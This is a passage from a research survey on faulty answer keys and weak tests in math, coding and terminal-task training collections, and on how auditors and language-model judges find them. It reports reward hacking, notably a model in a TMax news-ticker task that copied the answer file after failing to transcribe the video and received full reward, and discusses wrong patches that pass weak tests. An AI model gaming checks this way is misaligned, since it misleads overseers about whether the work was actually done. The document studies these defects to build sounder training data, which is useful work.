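None of these counts is a population rate. Half of the 4,000 questions in MathDebugger are faulty because Liang and colleagues balanced them that way. Of the 2,000 answers, 610 contain errors: 163 of 800 based on GSM8K (20%) and 447 of 1,200 based on MATH (37%). These shares depend on how the set was built, since Liang and colleagues deliberately included weak models and removed both faulty questions and answers that had several kinds of error. The shares also count flawed solutions, which can still reach the right final answer despite an expression error or a faulty argument.

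ValiMath contains 848 faulty questions out of 2,147 (39.5%), but its questions were also deliberately selected. Shen and colleagues put the share in their raw pool below 30%, based on preliminary experiments. That pool was written for this study and is not a released training set. To save the experts' time, they had Qwen2.5-72B classify the pool's questions as faulty or sound, then selected about 4,000, aiming for three flagged as faulty for each one classified as sound. If the final set kept that ratio, the model had flagged about 1,610 of its questions, and at most 848 of those (53%) were faulty.

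Liang and colleagues measured the agreement between annotators with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ),

where P is the observed agreement and Pₑ the agreement expected from guessing at the same overall rates. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. On whether an item was sound, kappa was 0.88 for the easier questions and 0.72 for the harder ones, and 0.87 and 0.76 for the answers. For individual fault types it ranged from 0.69, for contradictions in harder questions, to 0.91. Since half of the harder questions are faulty, Pₑ is about 0.5, and a kappa of 0.72 corresponds to 86% agreement. Two qualified people who had both solved the problem thus disagreed about one harder question in seven. With that much disagreement, a measured defect rate of a few percent depends heavily on who settles the disputes.

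Models that judged the same items did worse. On the easier answers, only three of the fourteen language models that Liang and colleagues tested beat the 79.6% accuracy of calling every answer correct. On the harder ones, the best model, OpenAI's o1, reached 78.6%, against 62.8% for calling every answer correct. In one geometry question, the conditions fixed the size of an angle, but the text also said that it was either 30° or 45°. o1 treated this as a choice between two cases and accepted the question. All fourteen models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably score higher.

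When DeepSeek-R1 tried to correct the faulty questions, human annotators accepted 94% of its repairs to unrealistic questions but only 52% of its repairs to those with missing conditions.

The ValiMath results can also be used to measure how much models' errors overlap. Shen and colleagues had several models apply the five checks and recorded which questions every model in a group approved.

| Models that had to approve | Questions kept | Faulty among those kept | Sound questions lost |
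|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,032 | 137 (13.3%) | 404 of 1,299 (31%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 910 | 95 (10.4%) | 484 (37%) |
| Five models | 714 | 54 (7.6%) | 639 (49%) |

DeepSeek-R1 approved 137 of the 848 faulty questions, and the published counts imply that Gemini 2.5 Pro approved 166. If their errors were independent, both would have approved about 27 of the same faulty questions (848 × 137/848 × 166/848). They both approved 95, three and a half times as many, although different companies built them. Some of the 95 may be sound questions that the experts mislabelled, and some faults are easy to overlook. Even so, the models' errors clearly aren't independent, which the disagreement formula requires them to be. Adding more models reduced the number of faulty questions slowly, and requiring five approvals removed half of the sound ones.

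### Programs run against model-written tests

In *OpenCodeInstruct*, Ahmad, Ficek and colleagues (2025) ran solutions to 5 million model-written programming exercises against model-written tests. The dataset is meant for imitation, but they suggest that its tests could be used for reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct wrote a solution and then ten tests for each exercise. The prompt for the tests included the solution and a warning that it might be wrong.

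In a random sample of 500,000 exercises, the solutions passed 72.4% of their tests on average. The results cluster at the extremes, with many solutions passing all ten tests and many passing none. For one experiment, the team assembled 500,000 solutions that failed every test, so such solutions make up at least 10% of the collection. At most 27.6% of the solutions in the sample can have failed every test, because a larger share would have put the average below 72.4%.

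A solution that fails every test may be completely wrong, but a program with an ordinary bug usually gets some cases right. Isolated mistakes in the tests don't explain total failure either. If each expected output had an independent 20% chance of being wrong, a correct program would fail all ten tests about once in ten million exercises. Total failure therefore suggests a single cause that affects every test. The tests might call the function by the wrong name, require a different type of result, or interpret the exercise differently. The solution might also crash before it returns anything. Ahmad and colleagues say the likely causes are incorrect tests and solutions that cannot practically run, for example because they exceed the time limit.

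Incorrect tests can arise from the instructions for writing them. The worked example in those instructions is a function that returns the first repeated character in a string, or Python's `None` if no character repeats. As printed in the paper, two of the five sample tests compare the result with the string `"None"` instead of the value `None`, so the correct function shown just above them would fail both.

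Other evidence also suggests that many of the solutions that failed every test are usable. The same model graded all solutions from 1 to 5, and those that failed every test averaged 4.22, against 4.53 for those that passed every test. The model may have been lenient towards its own work. But Ahmad and colleagues also trained a smaller model on 500,000 failing solutions and, separately, on 500,000 passing ones, and the difference was again modest. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, the model scored 80.0% after training on failing solutions and 83.1% after training on passing ones. On a second set, MBPP, the scores were 80.1% and 81.4%. These scores are weak evidence, because a model can learn style and structure from a program that computes the wrong result.

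Passing every test is weaker evidence of a correct solution than it seems, because the model could see the solution when it wrote the tests. If the solution contained a bug, the model could copy the resulting output into a test as the expected value. Ahmad and colleagues attribute many of the perfect scores to this kind of bias toward the model's own work.

AceCode-87K avoids this bias, because one model wrote its tests and another wrote the programs that filtered them. The filter discarded 26% of the questions derived from one existing exercise collection and about 31% of those from each of the two other sources. These rates describe the draft and don't measure the errors that remain in the released set. Training without the discarded tests gave better results, however. Zeng and colleagues trained a model to score programs, once with only the tests that passed the filter and once with all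 of them, and used each version to select the best of 16 programs by Llama-3.1-8B. The selected programs scored 47.7% on average across several benchmarks with the filter and 45.2% without it.

Zeng and colleagues also found that many programs failed every test because of small syntax errors or missing software packages, so they excluded those programs when training the scoring model. To decide whether the program or the tests are at fault, an auditor could run several independently written solutions. If they all return the same output and the test expects another, the test is more likely to be wrong, though the solutions may share an error, as with math problems.

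Answers to coding exercises can be wrong even when people wrote them. Zhu and Kang examined 600 random training items from BIRD, a collection in which people wrote database queries to answer questions in ordinary language. One author proposed corrections, a second checked them, and another joined when the two disagreed. They corrected 372 of the 600 items (62%). This rate is far above the 1.7% ceiling for the GSM8K sample, partly because the questions are often ambiguous and the answers depend on details of the database.

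### The same problems in many collections

An error in one collection can also reach others, because builders copy and rework one another's problems. In *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) traced where the mathematics problems in reinforcement learning datasets first appeared. They went through the datasets in order of release and matched identical problem texts. When a problem had no identical match, they searched for texts with a similar meaning and checked the matches by hand. They attributed more than 99% of 1,450,827 problems to 20 original sources.

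They class five of these sources as synthetic or weakly synthetic:

| Source | Problems |
|---|---|
| synthetic_math | 149,520 |
| orca_math | 125,311 |
| lila_synthetic | 86,172 |
| synthetic_amc | 83,407 |
| meta_math | 11,011 |

Together they supply 455,421 problems, or 31% of the total. The 18 collections the researchers list, including large source collections such as NuminaMath, have about 3.7 million entries, so each problem appears about two and a half times on average.

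Dataset builders often change problems when they reuse them. Eurus-2-RL-Data, for example, turned multiple-choice questions from NuminaMath into open-answer questions, and many later datasets adopted the converted versions. A mistake in such a conversion is copied into those datasets, and correcting it in one does not fix the copies in the others. Huang, Liu and colleagues traced where the problems came from but did not measure how many answers are wrong.

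Their records make it easy to check whether datasets give the same answer to the same problem. If two answers differ, at least one key is wrong or incomplete, unless the answers are different forms of the same value. The researchers include the share of problems with consistent answers in a quality score for each dataset. Matching answers are much weaker evidence that a key is correct than differing answers are that a key is wrong, because a copied key matches the original even when both are wrong.

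The copying extends to the problems that researchers use to test models. The team found 36,148 training items that closely match questions in 14 mathematics benchmarks. If a training set and a benchmark have the same wrong answer to a problem, a model that learns that answer will score higher on the benchmark.

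## Terminal tasks read by language-model judges

An auditor can recompute the answer to a math problem but can rarely do the same for a terminal task, because many different scripts, configurations and files can satisfy the same instruction. The auditor can instead give the task's files to a language model, called a judge, and ask whether they are consistent with each other. The judge only reads the files, without building a container or running commands, so it can review a whole collection.

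In August 2026, researchers at Salesforce and Carnegie Mellon University applied this method to three released collections, TMax, TermiGen and TerminalTraj, to find tasks whose rewards were sound enough to train on.

### The eight verdicts

For each task, GPT-5.4 read the instruction, the test program, and the recipe for the container with any data files in it. It decided whether a competent model that followed the instruction faithfully would understand the task and pass the tests, then gave the task one of eight verdicts.

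| Verdict | Meaning | Corresponding defect |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | correct work passes, and the tests really check whether the work is correct | none |
| Tests too weak | the tests accept work that does not solve the task | weak tests |
| Instruction–test mismatch | the tests check something that the instruction does not imply, or contradict it | over-strict tests or wrong answer key |
| Instruction–environment mismatch | a file, program or service that the task relies on is missing | unsolvable task |
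| Answer leak | the instruction or a supplied file reveals the expected answer | answer leak |
| Ambiguous instruction | two equally reasonable readings give different outputs, and the tests accept only one | underspecified statement |
| Trivial task | the task involves no meaningful work, such as copying a file | none |
| Other | any other fault, such as test code that crashes or a task that needs a network connection the container lacks | varies |

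A hard task counts as clean if it is fair. Tests judged "too weak" vary widely. Some check only the format of an output or accept a figure the model reports about its own work. Others search the source code for keywords, or use only fixed inputs, so a program could pass by printing the expected answers.

The definitions of "clean" and "too weak" overlap. Tests can be clean if they compare the output with a correct stored answer, but they are too weak if they use only fixed inputs. The weak tests in the invented customer-orders task do both, because they run the program only on orders.csv and compare the result with the correct name, "Ana". That comparison would be enough if the task asked only for the name, but it is too weak for a task that asks for a program that works on any file of this form. Several of the TMax tasks that the researchers describe ask for both a program and its output,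 so either verdict is defensible.

### Results for the three collections

| Collection | Clean | Tests too weak | The other six verdicts together |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMax | 35.8% | 40.4% | 23.8% |
| TermiGen | 10.1% | 51.4% | 38.5% |
| TerminalTraj | 3.3% | 67.2% | 29.5% |

These figures are shares of tasks. In the last column, mismatches between instruction and tests account for 19.6 of TermiGen's 38.5 percentage points. The TMax pool had 14,399 tasks, about 5,150 of them clean. Ivison and colleagues, who built TMax, count 3,556 tasks in TermiGen and 5,648 in TerminalTraj. If the audit covered all of those tasks, GPT-5.4 found about 360 clean ones in TermiGen and about 190 in TerminalTraj.

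The builders of both smaller collections aimed for tasks that a program could check. *TermiGen* (2026) describes how several cooperating models build each task in stages. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Terminal Agentic Trajectory Generation from Dockerized Environments*, write that each TerminalTraj task needs a suitable container, often its own, and a reliable check, which is difficult because the outputs vary too much for one standard method. GPT-5.4's verdicts suggest that the checks were the harder part.

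However, both teams used their tasks to collect recorded attempts for a model to imitate, not for reinforcement learning. Tests used this way only have to sort attempts by a model that has not been trained against them. Reinforcement learning trains the model toward whatever passes the tests, so a gap in them does more harm.

Ivison and colleagues ran Gemini-3-Flash eight times on each of 250 tasks from each collection. It passed at least once on 53% of the tasks from TMax, 66% from TermiGen and 65% from TerminalTraj. The model did better on the two collections that GPT-5.4 rated lower. Weaker tests or easier tasks in those two collections could explain this pattern.

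After GPT-5.4 read the TMax tasks, the Salesforce and Carnegie Mellon team had a capable model attempt the clean ones and kept the roughly 3,500 it solved. The other 1,650 or so, about a third of the clean tasks, may be sound but hard, though some may have faults that GPT-5.4 missed.

### Faults in individual TMax tasks

In one task, the model must transcribe a scrolling news ticker from a video. It is supposed to extract one frame per second, crop the strip at the bottom, run text recognition and join the fragments. The tests compare its transcript with the correct text in ground_truth.txt, which the model can also read, and require a similarity of at least 0.85. In one recorded attempt, a model processed the video, but its transcript reached a similarity of only 0.368. It then copied the text from the file and received full reward.

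In another task, the model has to write a program that decides whether login tokens are valid. The tests are meant to send random tokens to this program and a reference program and compare their decisions. But the recipe for the container never creates the reference program, so the tests cannot compare anything, even if the model's program is perfect. The instruction also gives the wrong location for an audio recording, though a model could find the recording by searching the disk.

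These two tasks share a design but fail in opposite ways. When tests compare work with a stored answer or a reference program, the tests must be able to read that file and the model must not. A third task has the same problem as the news ticker. The model must recover a 3 × 3 matrix from a voice memo and write a program that applies it, but the reference program, which contains the matrix, is in the same folder as the memo. The researchers give this as an example of a trivial task, although it better fits their definition of an answer leak.

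An over-strict test can also accept a wrong solution. In one task, the model must set up the web server Nginx to listen on 127.0.0.1:8080, an address that only programs on the same machine can reach. The usual way to do this is the line `listen 127.0.0.1:8080;`. The test rejects this line because it searches the configuration for the pattern `listen\s+8080\s*;`, which allows only whitespace between "listen" and "8080". It accepts `listen 8080;`, which makes the server listen on all the machine's network addresses instead of only 127.0.0.1.

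Some faults are nearly impossible to spot by reading alone. One task gives the formula p = (1 − e^(−x)) × p₀ and asks for the result to six decimal places. For x = 2.99 and p₀ = 0.7, the result is 0.664799. The expected value in the tests is 0.664815, which differs by more than the tolerance, so the tests reject the correct answer. The stored number looks plausible, and a judge would have to do the calculation to notice the error. The researchers describe this fault when discussing an attempt that had the right value but received no reward.

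Faults judged "too weak", the most common verdict, vary in seriousness. One task asks for a C program that watches a folder for new log files, passes them through a filter script and updates its records so that a crash cannot leave an update half finished. The tests check that a process with the right name is running, that the output files exist, and that the totals are right before and after a new file arrives. A Python program could pass, but it would still have to do most of what the task asks.

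Another task asks for a script that reads several configuration files and writes a report from them. The tests check only for certain lines in the finished report and never run the script, so a model could write the report directly and submit a script that does nothing. Both tasks received the same verdict, but the second rewards a model for skipping the main part of the work.

### A second judge

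To find out whether another model would agree with GPT-5.4, the researchers gave 120 of the TMax tasks to Claude Opus 4.8. They chose 15 tasks from each of GPT-5.4's eight verdicts, removed the labels and shuffled the tasks. Claude read the same material as GPT-5.4 for each task and gave its own verdict.

| GPT-5.4's verdict | Claude: clean | Claude: defective | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 6 | 9 | 15 |
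| Defective | 11 | 94 | 105 |
| Total | 17 | 103 | 120 |

The two models agreed on which of the eight verdicts to give for 27 tasks (22.5%). Because the sample has equal numbers of every verdict, random guessing would produce about 15 matches (12.5%). Both models considered 94 of the tasks defective, but they named the same fault in only 21 of those. The researchers point out that a task can have several faults, so models that name different ones may both be right. This could explain disagreements about the type of fault, but not about whether a task has one.

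The models agreed on whether a task was clean or defective in 100 of 120 cases (83.3%). Seven eighths of the sample came from tasks GPT-5.4 had judged defective, so a judge that called every task defective without reading it would have agreed with GPT-5.4 more often, in 105 cases (87.5%). Kappa is only about 0.28, compared with 0.72 to 0.88 for the human annotators of the MathDebugger questions.

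The agreement was also lopsided. Claude upheld 94 of the 105 defective labels (89.5%) but only 6 of the 15 clean ones (40%). The researchers conclude that their clean rates may be too high. If the same proportions held for the whole TMax pool, Claude would consider this share of it clean:

0.358 × 6/15 + 0.642 × 11/105 = 0.143 + 0.067 = 0.210.

The clean share would fall from 35.8% to about 21%. This calculation is only an illustration, for three reasons. One is that the sample had only 15 tasks labeled clean. Claude upheld 6 of those labels, which gives a 95% interval of 20% to 64% for the share of clean labels it would uphold. This uncertainty alone would put the clean share anywhere between about 14% and 30%.

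The selection of the defective tasks matters even more. Tasks with weak tests make up 63% of the defective tasks in the pool, but only 15 of the 105 in the sample. The published comparison does not show how GPT-5.4 classified the 11 tasks that Claude cleared. If all 11 were among the 15 with weak tests, Claude would clear nearly three quarters of the defective tasks in that group, and the estimated clean share would rise to 44%. If none were, and Claude cleared tasks from the other six groups at equal rates, the estimate would fall to 17%. The researchers could have avoided this problem by publishing the breakdown or drawing a random sample from the whole pool.

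Finally, Claude's verdict is a second opinion that may be wrong, so the 21% estimates the share of tasks Claude would call clean. To learn what share actually are clean, people would have to examine a sample or run solutions against the tests.

### The builders' own classification

Ivison and colleagues adopted the eight verdicts for their own review. GPT-5.6 Sol classified all 14,601 original TMax tasks, then tried to repair those with the three most common faults. It wrote stricter tests or removed leaked material from the container recipe. The builders dropped every task with another fault and every task that received no repair.

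| Verdict | Tasks | Share | Repaired | Kept without repair | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests too weak | 11,160 | 76.4% | 10,990 | 0 | 170 |
| Answer leak | 1,592 | 10.9% | 1,018 | 0 | 574 |
| Clean | 1,125 | 7.7% | 0 | 1,125 | 0 |
| Instruction–test mismatch | 441 | 3.0% | 432 | 0 | 9 |
| Instruction–environment mismatch | 177 | 1.2% | 0 | 0 | 177 |
| Other | 83 | 0.6% | 0 | 0 | 83 |
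| Ambiguous instruction | 23 | 0.2% | 0 | 0 | 23 |
| Trivial task | 0 | 0.0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 14,601 | 100.0% | 12,440 | 1,125 | 1,036 |

The released collection of 13,565 tasks contains 12,440 that were repaired and 1,125 that were clean, so more than nine in ten were repaired by the same model that diagnosed their faults.

Repairs reached 98% of the tasks with weak tests or mismatches but only 64% of those with leaks. Leaks may be harder to repair because, as in the news-ticker task, the tests can read the same file that gives away the answer. Deleting that file also breaks the tests, so the repair has to change both the file and the tests.

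The table covers only the original tasks, so it does not show how many defects remain after repair. Ivison and colleagues note that the judge did not necessarily reclassify repaired tasks. Stricter tests can also introduce a new defect by rejecting correct work. Running a known correct solution would expose some of these errors, but the builders had skipped the step in which a strong model solves each task. Training on the repaired tasks gave better results than training on the originals, which suggests that the repairs did more good than harm.

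### Why the classifications differ

GPT-5.4 judged 35.8% of TMax tasks clean, 40.4% to have weak tests, and 23.8% to have other faults. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the shares were 7.7%, 76.4%, and 15.9%. Differences between the tasks can hardly explain this gap, since the two pools differ in size by only 202 tasks. Even if GPT-5.4 approved every task that Sol called clean, Sol still rejected at least 78% of the tasks that GPT-5.4 approved. Claude rejected 9 of the 15 it saw.

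The wording of the verdicts may account for part of the gap. Ivison and colleagues call a task "clean" if the judge detected no issues, and call its tests too weak if they do not "fully test the final state". Almost any set of tests leaves something unchecked, so a literal reader could call the tests too weak in most tasks. The earlier audit explicitly allowed a comparison with a correct stored answer. Ivison and colleagues also define a leak more broadly, counting any task whose container initially holds the answer or the tests.

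Sol is also newer than GPT-5.4 and may detect more real gaps, or it may report possible gaps more readily. The two models in the SWE-Gym audit also differed widely in how many of the same patches they labelled incorrect. Having both judges classify the same tasks with both sets of definitions would separate the effect of the model from that of the wording.

Each task has only one verdict, so the share of each fault depends on which fault the judge treats as most important. If Sol put weak tests first, a task with weak tests and an ambiguous instruction would appear only under weak tests. The true share of tasks with an ambiguous instruction could therefore be much higher than the reported 0.2%. Trivial tasks could be undercounted in the same way. Sol found none, but GPT-5.4 had found at least 15, enough to fill its part of the sample for Claude. Having only one verdict also affects the repairs,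 because a model that only strengthens the tests may leave a second fault in place.

The two projects also used the verdicts differently. The earlier team discarded tasks judged defective, so each false alarm removed a usable task. Ivison and colleagues repaired most of theirs, so a false alarm usually led only to an unnecessary repair. An oversensitive judge was a smaller problem for them, as long as its stricter tests still accepted correct work.

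### Suspected and demonstrated faults

A language-model judge can read far more tasks than human annotators can. Annotators spent an hour or more on each objective task in *QUEST*. At that rate, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need more than seven years to check the 14,601 tasks in TMax. A judge can also find weak tests and answer leaks, which running the reference solution does not reveal.

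Reading a task is less suited to finding faults that appear only when it runs, such as a service that fails to start or a package that no longer installs. It can also raise false alarms. For example, a file missing from the container's recipe might still arrive with the tests, and running the task would quickly show whether it does. The Salesforce and Carnegie Mellon researchers warn that their verdicts include both missed faults and false alarms.

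The verdict "too weak" is the hardest to confirm by reading, because it is a prediction that a wrong solution would pass the tests. If the tests never run a required script, the prediction is almost certainly correct. If they run a program on ten fixed inputs, it is correct only if a program can get all ten right without solving the general problem. A model could confirm the prediction by writing such a program and running the tests on it.

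*Veritas* (2026), a paper on generating verifiers for agent tasks, applies this stricter standard to six benchmarks. For verifiers that are programs, a model reads the source code and lists the boundaries between what the program accepts and rejects. Once the reference solution has earned full marks, the model writes outputs to test those boundaries. Without that check, a rejected output might only show that the environment is broken. A suspected defect counts only after the real verifier has misjudged an actual output.

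Of 66 tasks audited in Terminal-Bench 4.0, 6 (9%) accepted a corrupted output that a further review found to be defective. The TMax figures are much higher, at 40.4% and 76.4%, but they measure something different because they include weaknesses that no one has exploited, some of which may not exist. The 9% is a minimum, since the auditors could demonstrate a weakness only when they had a suitable wrong output. Terminal-Bench may also have better tests, as it is a benchmark rather than a synthetic training collection.

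The same paper also examined MCP-Atlas, another of the six benchmarks, in which a language model scores the answers to every task. This judge changed its verdict on 72 of 500 tasks (14%) when it received identical input again. On 47 tasks, it rejected a correct answer because of different wording. Scoring an answer differs from auditing a task, but similar inconsistency could explain some of the disagreement between GPT-5.4 and Claude. Having GPT-5.4 classify the same 120 tasks twice would show how much of that disagreement its own inconsistency could explain.

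Agreement between judges does not prove that a task is defective, because models can make the same mistake, as they did on the ValiMath questions. In the SWE-Gym audit, people reviewed a sample of the models' flags. Neither team reports a comparable human review of the TMax verdicts, so we don't know what share of the weak-test labels reviewers would confirm.

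## Wrong and alternative patches run against coding tasks

A model that reads a coding task can predict that a wrong patch would pass the tests. It can also write the patch and run the tests on it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, published an audit of this kind in October 2026. The team, from the software company Snowflake and three American universities, wanted sound tasks for training a coding model. It took 21,099 Python tasks from three released collections:

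- 3,606 came from R2E-Gym, whose statements a model wrote from real code changes.
- 6,584 came from SWE-rebench V2, which pairs GitHub issues with the developers' own tests.
- 10,909 came from Scale-SWE, which also starts with real code changes but has model-written statements and some model-written tests.

### Running the original tests again

The builders of all three collections had already applied the fail-to-pass check. Liu and colleagues repeated it without using a model and eliminated 3,238 tasks (15.3%).

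| Outcome | R2E-Gym | SWE-rebench V2 | Scale-SWE | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No container image | 0 | 0 | 310 | 310 |
| No reliable measurement | 69 | 317 | 197 | 583 |
| Failed the check | 22 | 959 | 1,364 | 2,345 |
| Passed | 3,515 | 5,308 | 9,038 | 17,861 |

Of the 583 tasks without a reliable measurement, 321 had tests that did not start or load, 193 had a sandbox or command failure, and 69 had code that failed its own tests even with the reference patch. Liu and colleagues count these as failures of their measurement, not as defects.

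The 2,345 tasks that failed the check fall into four groups:

- In 1,652, the reference patch does not make the required tests pass.
- In 391, there is no usable fail-to-pass test, for example because the tests already pass on the original code.
- In 126, the reference patch cannot be applied to the code.
- In 176, the tests use a framework other than pytest, and the audit's recording tool captured nothing.

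Excluding the last group, which reflects a limit of the tool, 2,169 tasks (10.3% of the total) failed a check they had supposedly passed before release. Some of these may have worked on the builders' machines. Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-rebench V2*, warn that external packages and network resources can change or disappear even when a task comes with a container. Test order can also matter, because one test may leave behind files or settings that affect the next, so the Scale-SWE builders fixed the order.

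### Two kinds of trial patch

The remaining 17,861 tasks went to a judge, the model Qwen3.8-27B, which could run commands in each task's container. It saw the statement, the tests and the reference patch. It also had a record of which assertions fail on the original code and pass with the reference patch, since these decide whether a fix earns the reward. The judge answered three questions in order:

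1. Does the reference patch fix the problem in the statement?
2. Do the tests check what the statement asks for?
3. Does the statement mention everything the tests require?

To answer the second question, the judge wrote two kinds of patches and scored them with the program that gives the reward in training. Some were wrong but plausible, such as a fix that covers only the reported example, and the tests were too weak if such a patch earned full reward. Others were correct but differed from the reference, and the tests were over-strict if one of these earned nothing. In the invented customer-orders task, a program that prints the customer with the most orders would expose the weak tests, and a correct program that does not import the csv module would expose the over-strict test.

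Trying both kinds matters because a judge told to look only for weak tests would have a reason to find them everywhere.

| Verdict | R2E-Gym | SWE-rebench V2 | Scale-SWE | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound as released | 1,756 (50.0%) | 1,303 (24.5%) | 3,208 (35.5%) | 6,267 (35.1%) |
| Underspecified statement, rewritten | 330 (9.4%) | 473 (8.9%) | 430 (4.8%) | 1,233 (6.9%) |
| Weak tests | 986 (28.1%) | 1,155 (21.8%) | 3,210 (35.5%) | 5,351 (30.0%) |
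| Over-strict tests | 282 (8.0%) | 1,227 (23.1%) | 1,634 (18.1%) | 3,143 (17.6%) |
| Off-target tests | 28 (0.8%) | 642 (12.1%) | 215 (2.4%) | 885 (5.0%) |
| Faulty reference patch | 96 (2.7%) | 499 (9.4%) | 331 (3.7%) | 926 (5.2%) |
| No usable verdict | 37 (1.1%) | 9 (0.2%) | 10 (0.1%) | 56 (0.3%) |
| Tasks judged | 3,515 | 5,308 | 9,038 | 17,861 |

Off-target tests check something other than what the statement asks for. Of the 926 faulty reference patches, 814 fix only part of the problem. In all, the judge found a fault in 11,538 tasks, or 64.6% of those that had passed the fail-to-pass check.

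Each task has only one verdict, as in the TMax audits, so the shares given for individual faults are too low. Another 307 tasks with weak tests were counted under faulty reference patches, and including them would raise the share with weak tests to at least 31.7%. The judge also noted an underspecified statement in 2,027 tasks (11.3%), 792 of which were rejected for another fault.

Giving each task a single verdict also distorts comparisons between the collections. SWE-rebench V2 has the lowest share of tasks rejected for weak tests, partly because so many of its tasks received a different verdict. Among tasks that were either accepted or rejected for weak tests, 32% were rejected in R2E-Gym, 39% in SWE-rebench V2 and 47% in Scale-SWE.

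### Individual tasks

One R2E-Gym task concerns Pillow, a Python library for editing images. According to the task statement, `ImageOps.invert` crashes on images that contain only black and white pixels, when it should return the image with black and white swapped. The only test that decides the reward calls the function on such an image but contains no assertions, so it doesn't check the result.

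The test still passes the fail-to-pass check because the function crashes on the original code but not with the reference patch. Any other patch that prevents the crash also passes the test. The judge wrote one that returns the image unchanged and another that converts it to greyscale first and returns the wrong type of image. Both earned full reward, though neither implements the behaviour described in the task statement.

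One Scale-SWE task asks for a property that is true when a Python import begins with a dot, as in `from .foo import bar`. The judge's wrong patch checks for a dot anywhere in the module name, so it also returns true for `import foo.bar`, even though the task statement rules that out. The patch passes all 60 tests because none of them uses a name with a dot in the middle.

One over-strict task from SWE-rebench V2 concerns `waagent`, a Microsoft Azure program whose help text omits the option `-show-configuration`. The original function `usage()` prints the help text. The reference patch adds the missing option but also makes the function return the text, and the test checks the returned text for that option. The judge wrote a patch that added the option to the printed text and confirmed that it appeared on the screen. This patch fixes the reported problem but received no reward.

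One task for Cookiecutter, a tool that creates projects from templates, has an underspecified statement. The issue describes existing files disappearing when a hook (a script that runs during project creation) fails. Two of the three required tests also check that the files survive a different failure, an undefined variable in the template. A patch that fixes only the reported case passes one test and receives no reward.

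The `waagent` and Cookiecutter tests both require something that the task statement omits. Liu and colleagues added the missing behavior to the Cookiecutter statement because users would notice whether their files survive. They discarded the `waagent` task, where the omitted detail was whether an internal function returns or prints its text. Users wouldn't notice that difference, and adding the requirement would have turned a request to fix a bug into a request to copy the reference patch.

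### How reliable the verdicts are

Each verdict on the tests relies on a score from running a patch and the judge's opinion of whether that patch is correct. The scores are strong evidence, but the audit's records of them are the judge's own accounts, and Liu and colleagues did not independently rerun the patches.

The judge's opinion is open to dispute in some cases, though not for the Pillow patch that returns the image unchanged. According to one SWE-rebench V2 issue, Python has renamed a class from `EnumMeta` to `EnumType`, and the library Amaranth should "follow suit". The judge's wrong patch adds a single line that makes `EnumType` a second name for the existing class, and it passes all 20 tests. The judge considered the tests too weak because the class is still called `EnumMeta` internally. But most users could import and use the new name, so a lenient reviewer might accept the patch.

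When the team later tried to improve the weak tests, the same model re-examined the 5,351 tasks and rated the tests adequate in 281 (5.3%). The share was 11.9% in R2E-Gym and about 4% in the other two collections. For each of these tasks, either the first patch was not wrong or the model missed a weakness the second time.

A second model would help to separate these possibilities. Zhang and colleagues found over-strict tests in 1,091 SWE-Gym tasks. Both of their model families confirmed 963 of these, and only one family confirmed the other 128 (12%). Liu and colleagues used one judge, so they have no comparable figure.

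*Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) gives some idea of how often models object to sound tests when they label tasks by reading alone. Three models, including Qwen3.8-27B, labelled tasks that human annotators had already judged. Models working from a fixed list of criteria often raised false alarms, so the researchers supplied lessons drawn from earlier annotations. On average, the models still flagged 15.1% of the test suites that people considered adequate. Qwen3.8-27B probably raised fewer false alarms in the Arctic-SWE audit, because it had to support each claim of weak or over-strict tests with a patch that had run.

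The opposite error, missing a real fault, is probably common. Even if all the judge's wrong patches fail the tests, another wrong patch might pass. The 6,267 tasks listed as sound are therefore those in which one model searched for faults and found none. The SWE-Gym audit, which covered every assertion, searched for over-strict tests more thoroughly. It found them in 48% of its 2,265 tasks, or 55% of the 2,001 left after an initial screening. In SWE-rebench V2, which also uses human-written issues and tests, over-strict tests and underspecified statements together account for 32%. Some of that gap may reflect real differences between the collections, but a less thorough search would also produce it.

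A passing wrong patch shows that a weakness exists, not that a model in training would exploit it. Liu and colleagues describe their wrong patches as ones that a solver could write from the statement alone, but the judge had seen the tests and knew which assertions mattered, so it could target the gaps in them. A model in training doesn't have this information, though it makes many attempts, and training reinforces any shortcut that succeeds. The team's training comparisons suggest that the verdicts reflect real differences, since a model trained on accepted tasks did better than one trained mostly on rejected tasks.

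### What SWE-rebench V2 and R2E-Gym had checked

In all three collections, the builders added checks beyond the fail-to-pass check. These mostly tested whether correct solutions might fail, so they could catch over-strict tests and unclear task statements but few weak tests.

SWE-rebench V2 contains 32,079 tasks in 20 programming languages. Badertdinov and colleagues began their final checks with 41,349 tasks that had at least one fail-to-pass test. They removed 8,300 tasks (20%) because at least one of three language models rated the issue too unclear to implement. They also ran the tests three times and removed another 970 tasks whose results changed between runs.

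In a trial on 1,699 human-rated tasks, gpt-oss-120b, one of the three models, used the prompt that the team later adopted. It flagged only 10% of the issues that people had called underspecified, although 83% of its objections were correct. Requiring approval from all three models should catch more, but no published trial combines them with this prompt. The Arctic-SWE judge still found many incomplete statements in SWE-rebench V2 and had to rewrite 26.6% of the tasks it accepted, compared with 15.8% for R2E-Gym and 11.8% for Scale-SWE.

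Badertdinov and colleagues looked for faults in the tests by having seven models attempt 300 tasks, three times each, and studying the failures. Some tests failed because of behavior unrelated to the issue. Others required names that the issue did not mention, and some issues relied on web pages that the model might be unable to open. The team then used gpt-oss-120b to label these problems throughout the collection. The labels appear to identify tasks that models rarely solve. In a small comparison, Gemini 3 Flash had three attempts at each task and solved 34% of those without a problem label, but only 4% of those with one.

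Faulty tasks stay in the dataset alongside these labels, so a user who ignores the labels trains on those tasks too. The labels also describe only reasons why correct work might fail, so a task that accepts almost anything, like the Pillow one, could appear to have no defects.

Each SWE-rebench V2 task also comes with a list of the names and arguments of the functions and classes its tests use. A trainer can add this list to the statement, which would make some over-strict tests fair. Liu and colleagues print the two-sentence Amaranth issue as the complete statement, which suggests their audit left these lists out. The figure of 23.1% of tasks with over-strict tests may therefore be too high for someone who includes the lists in training.

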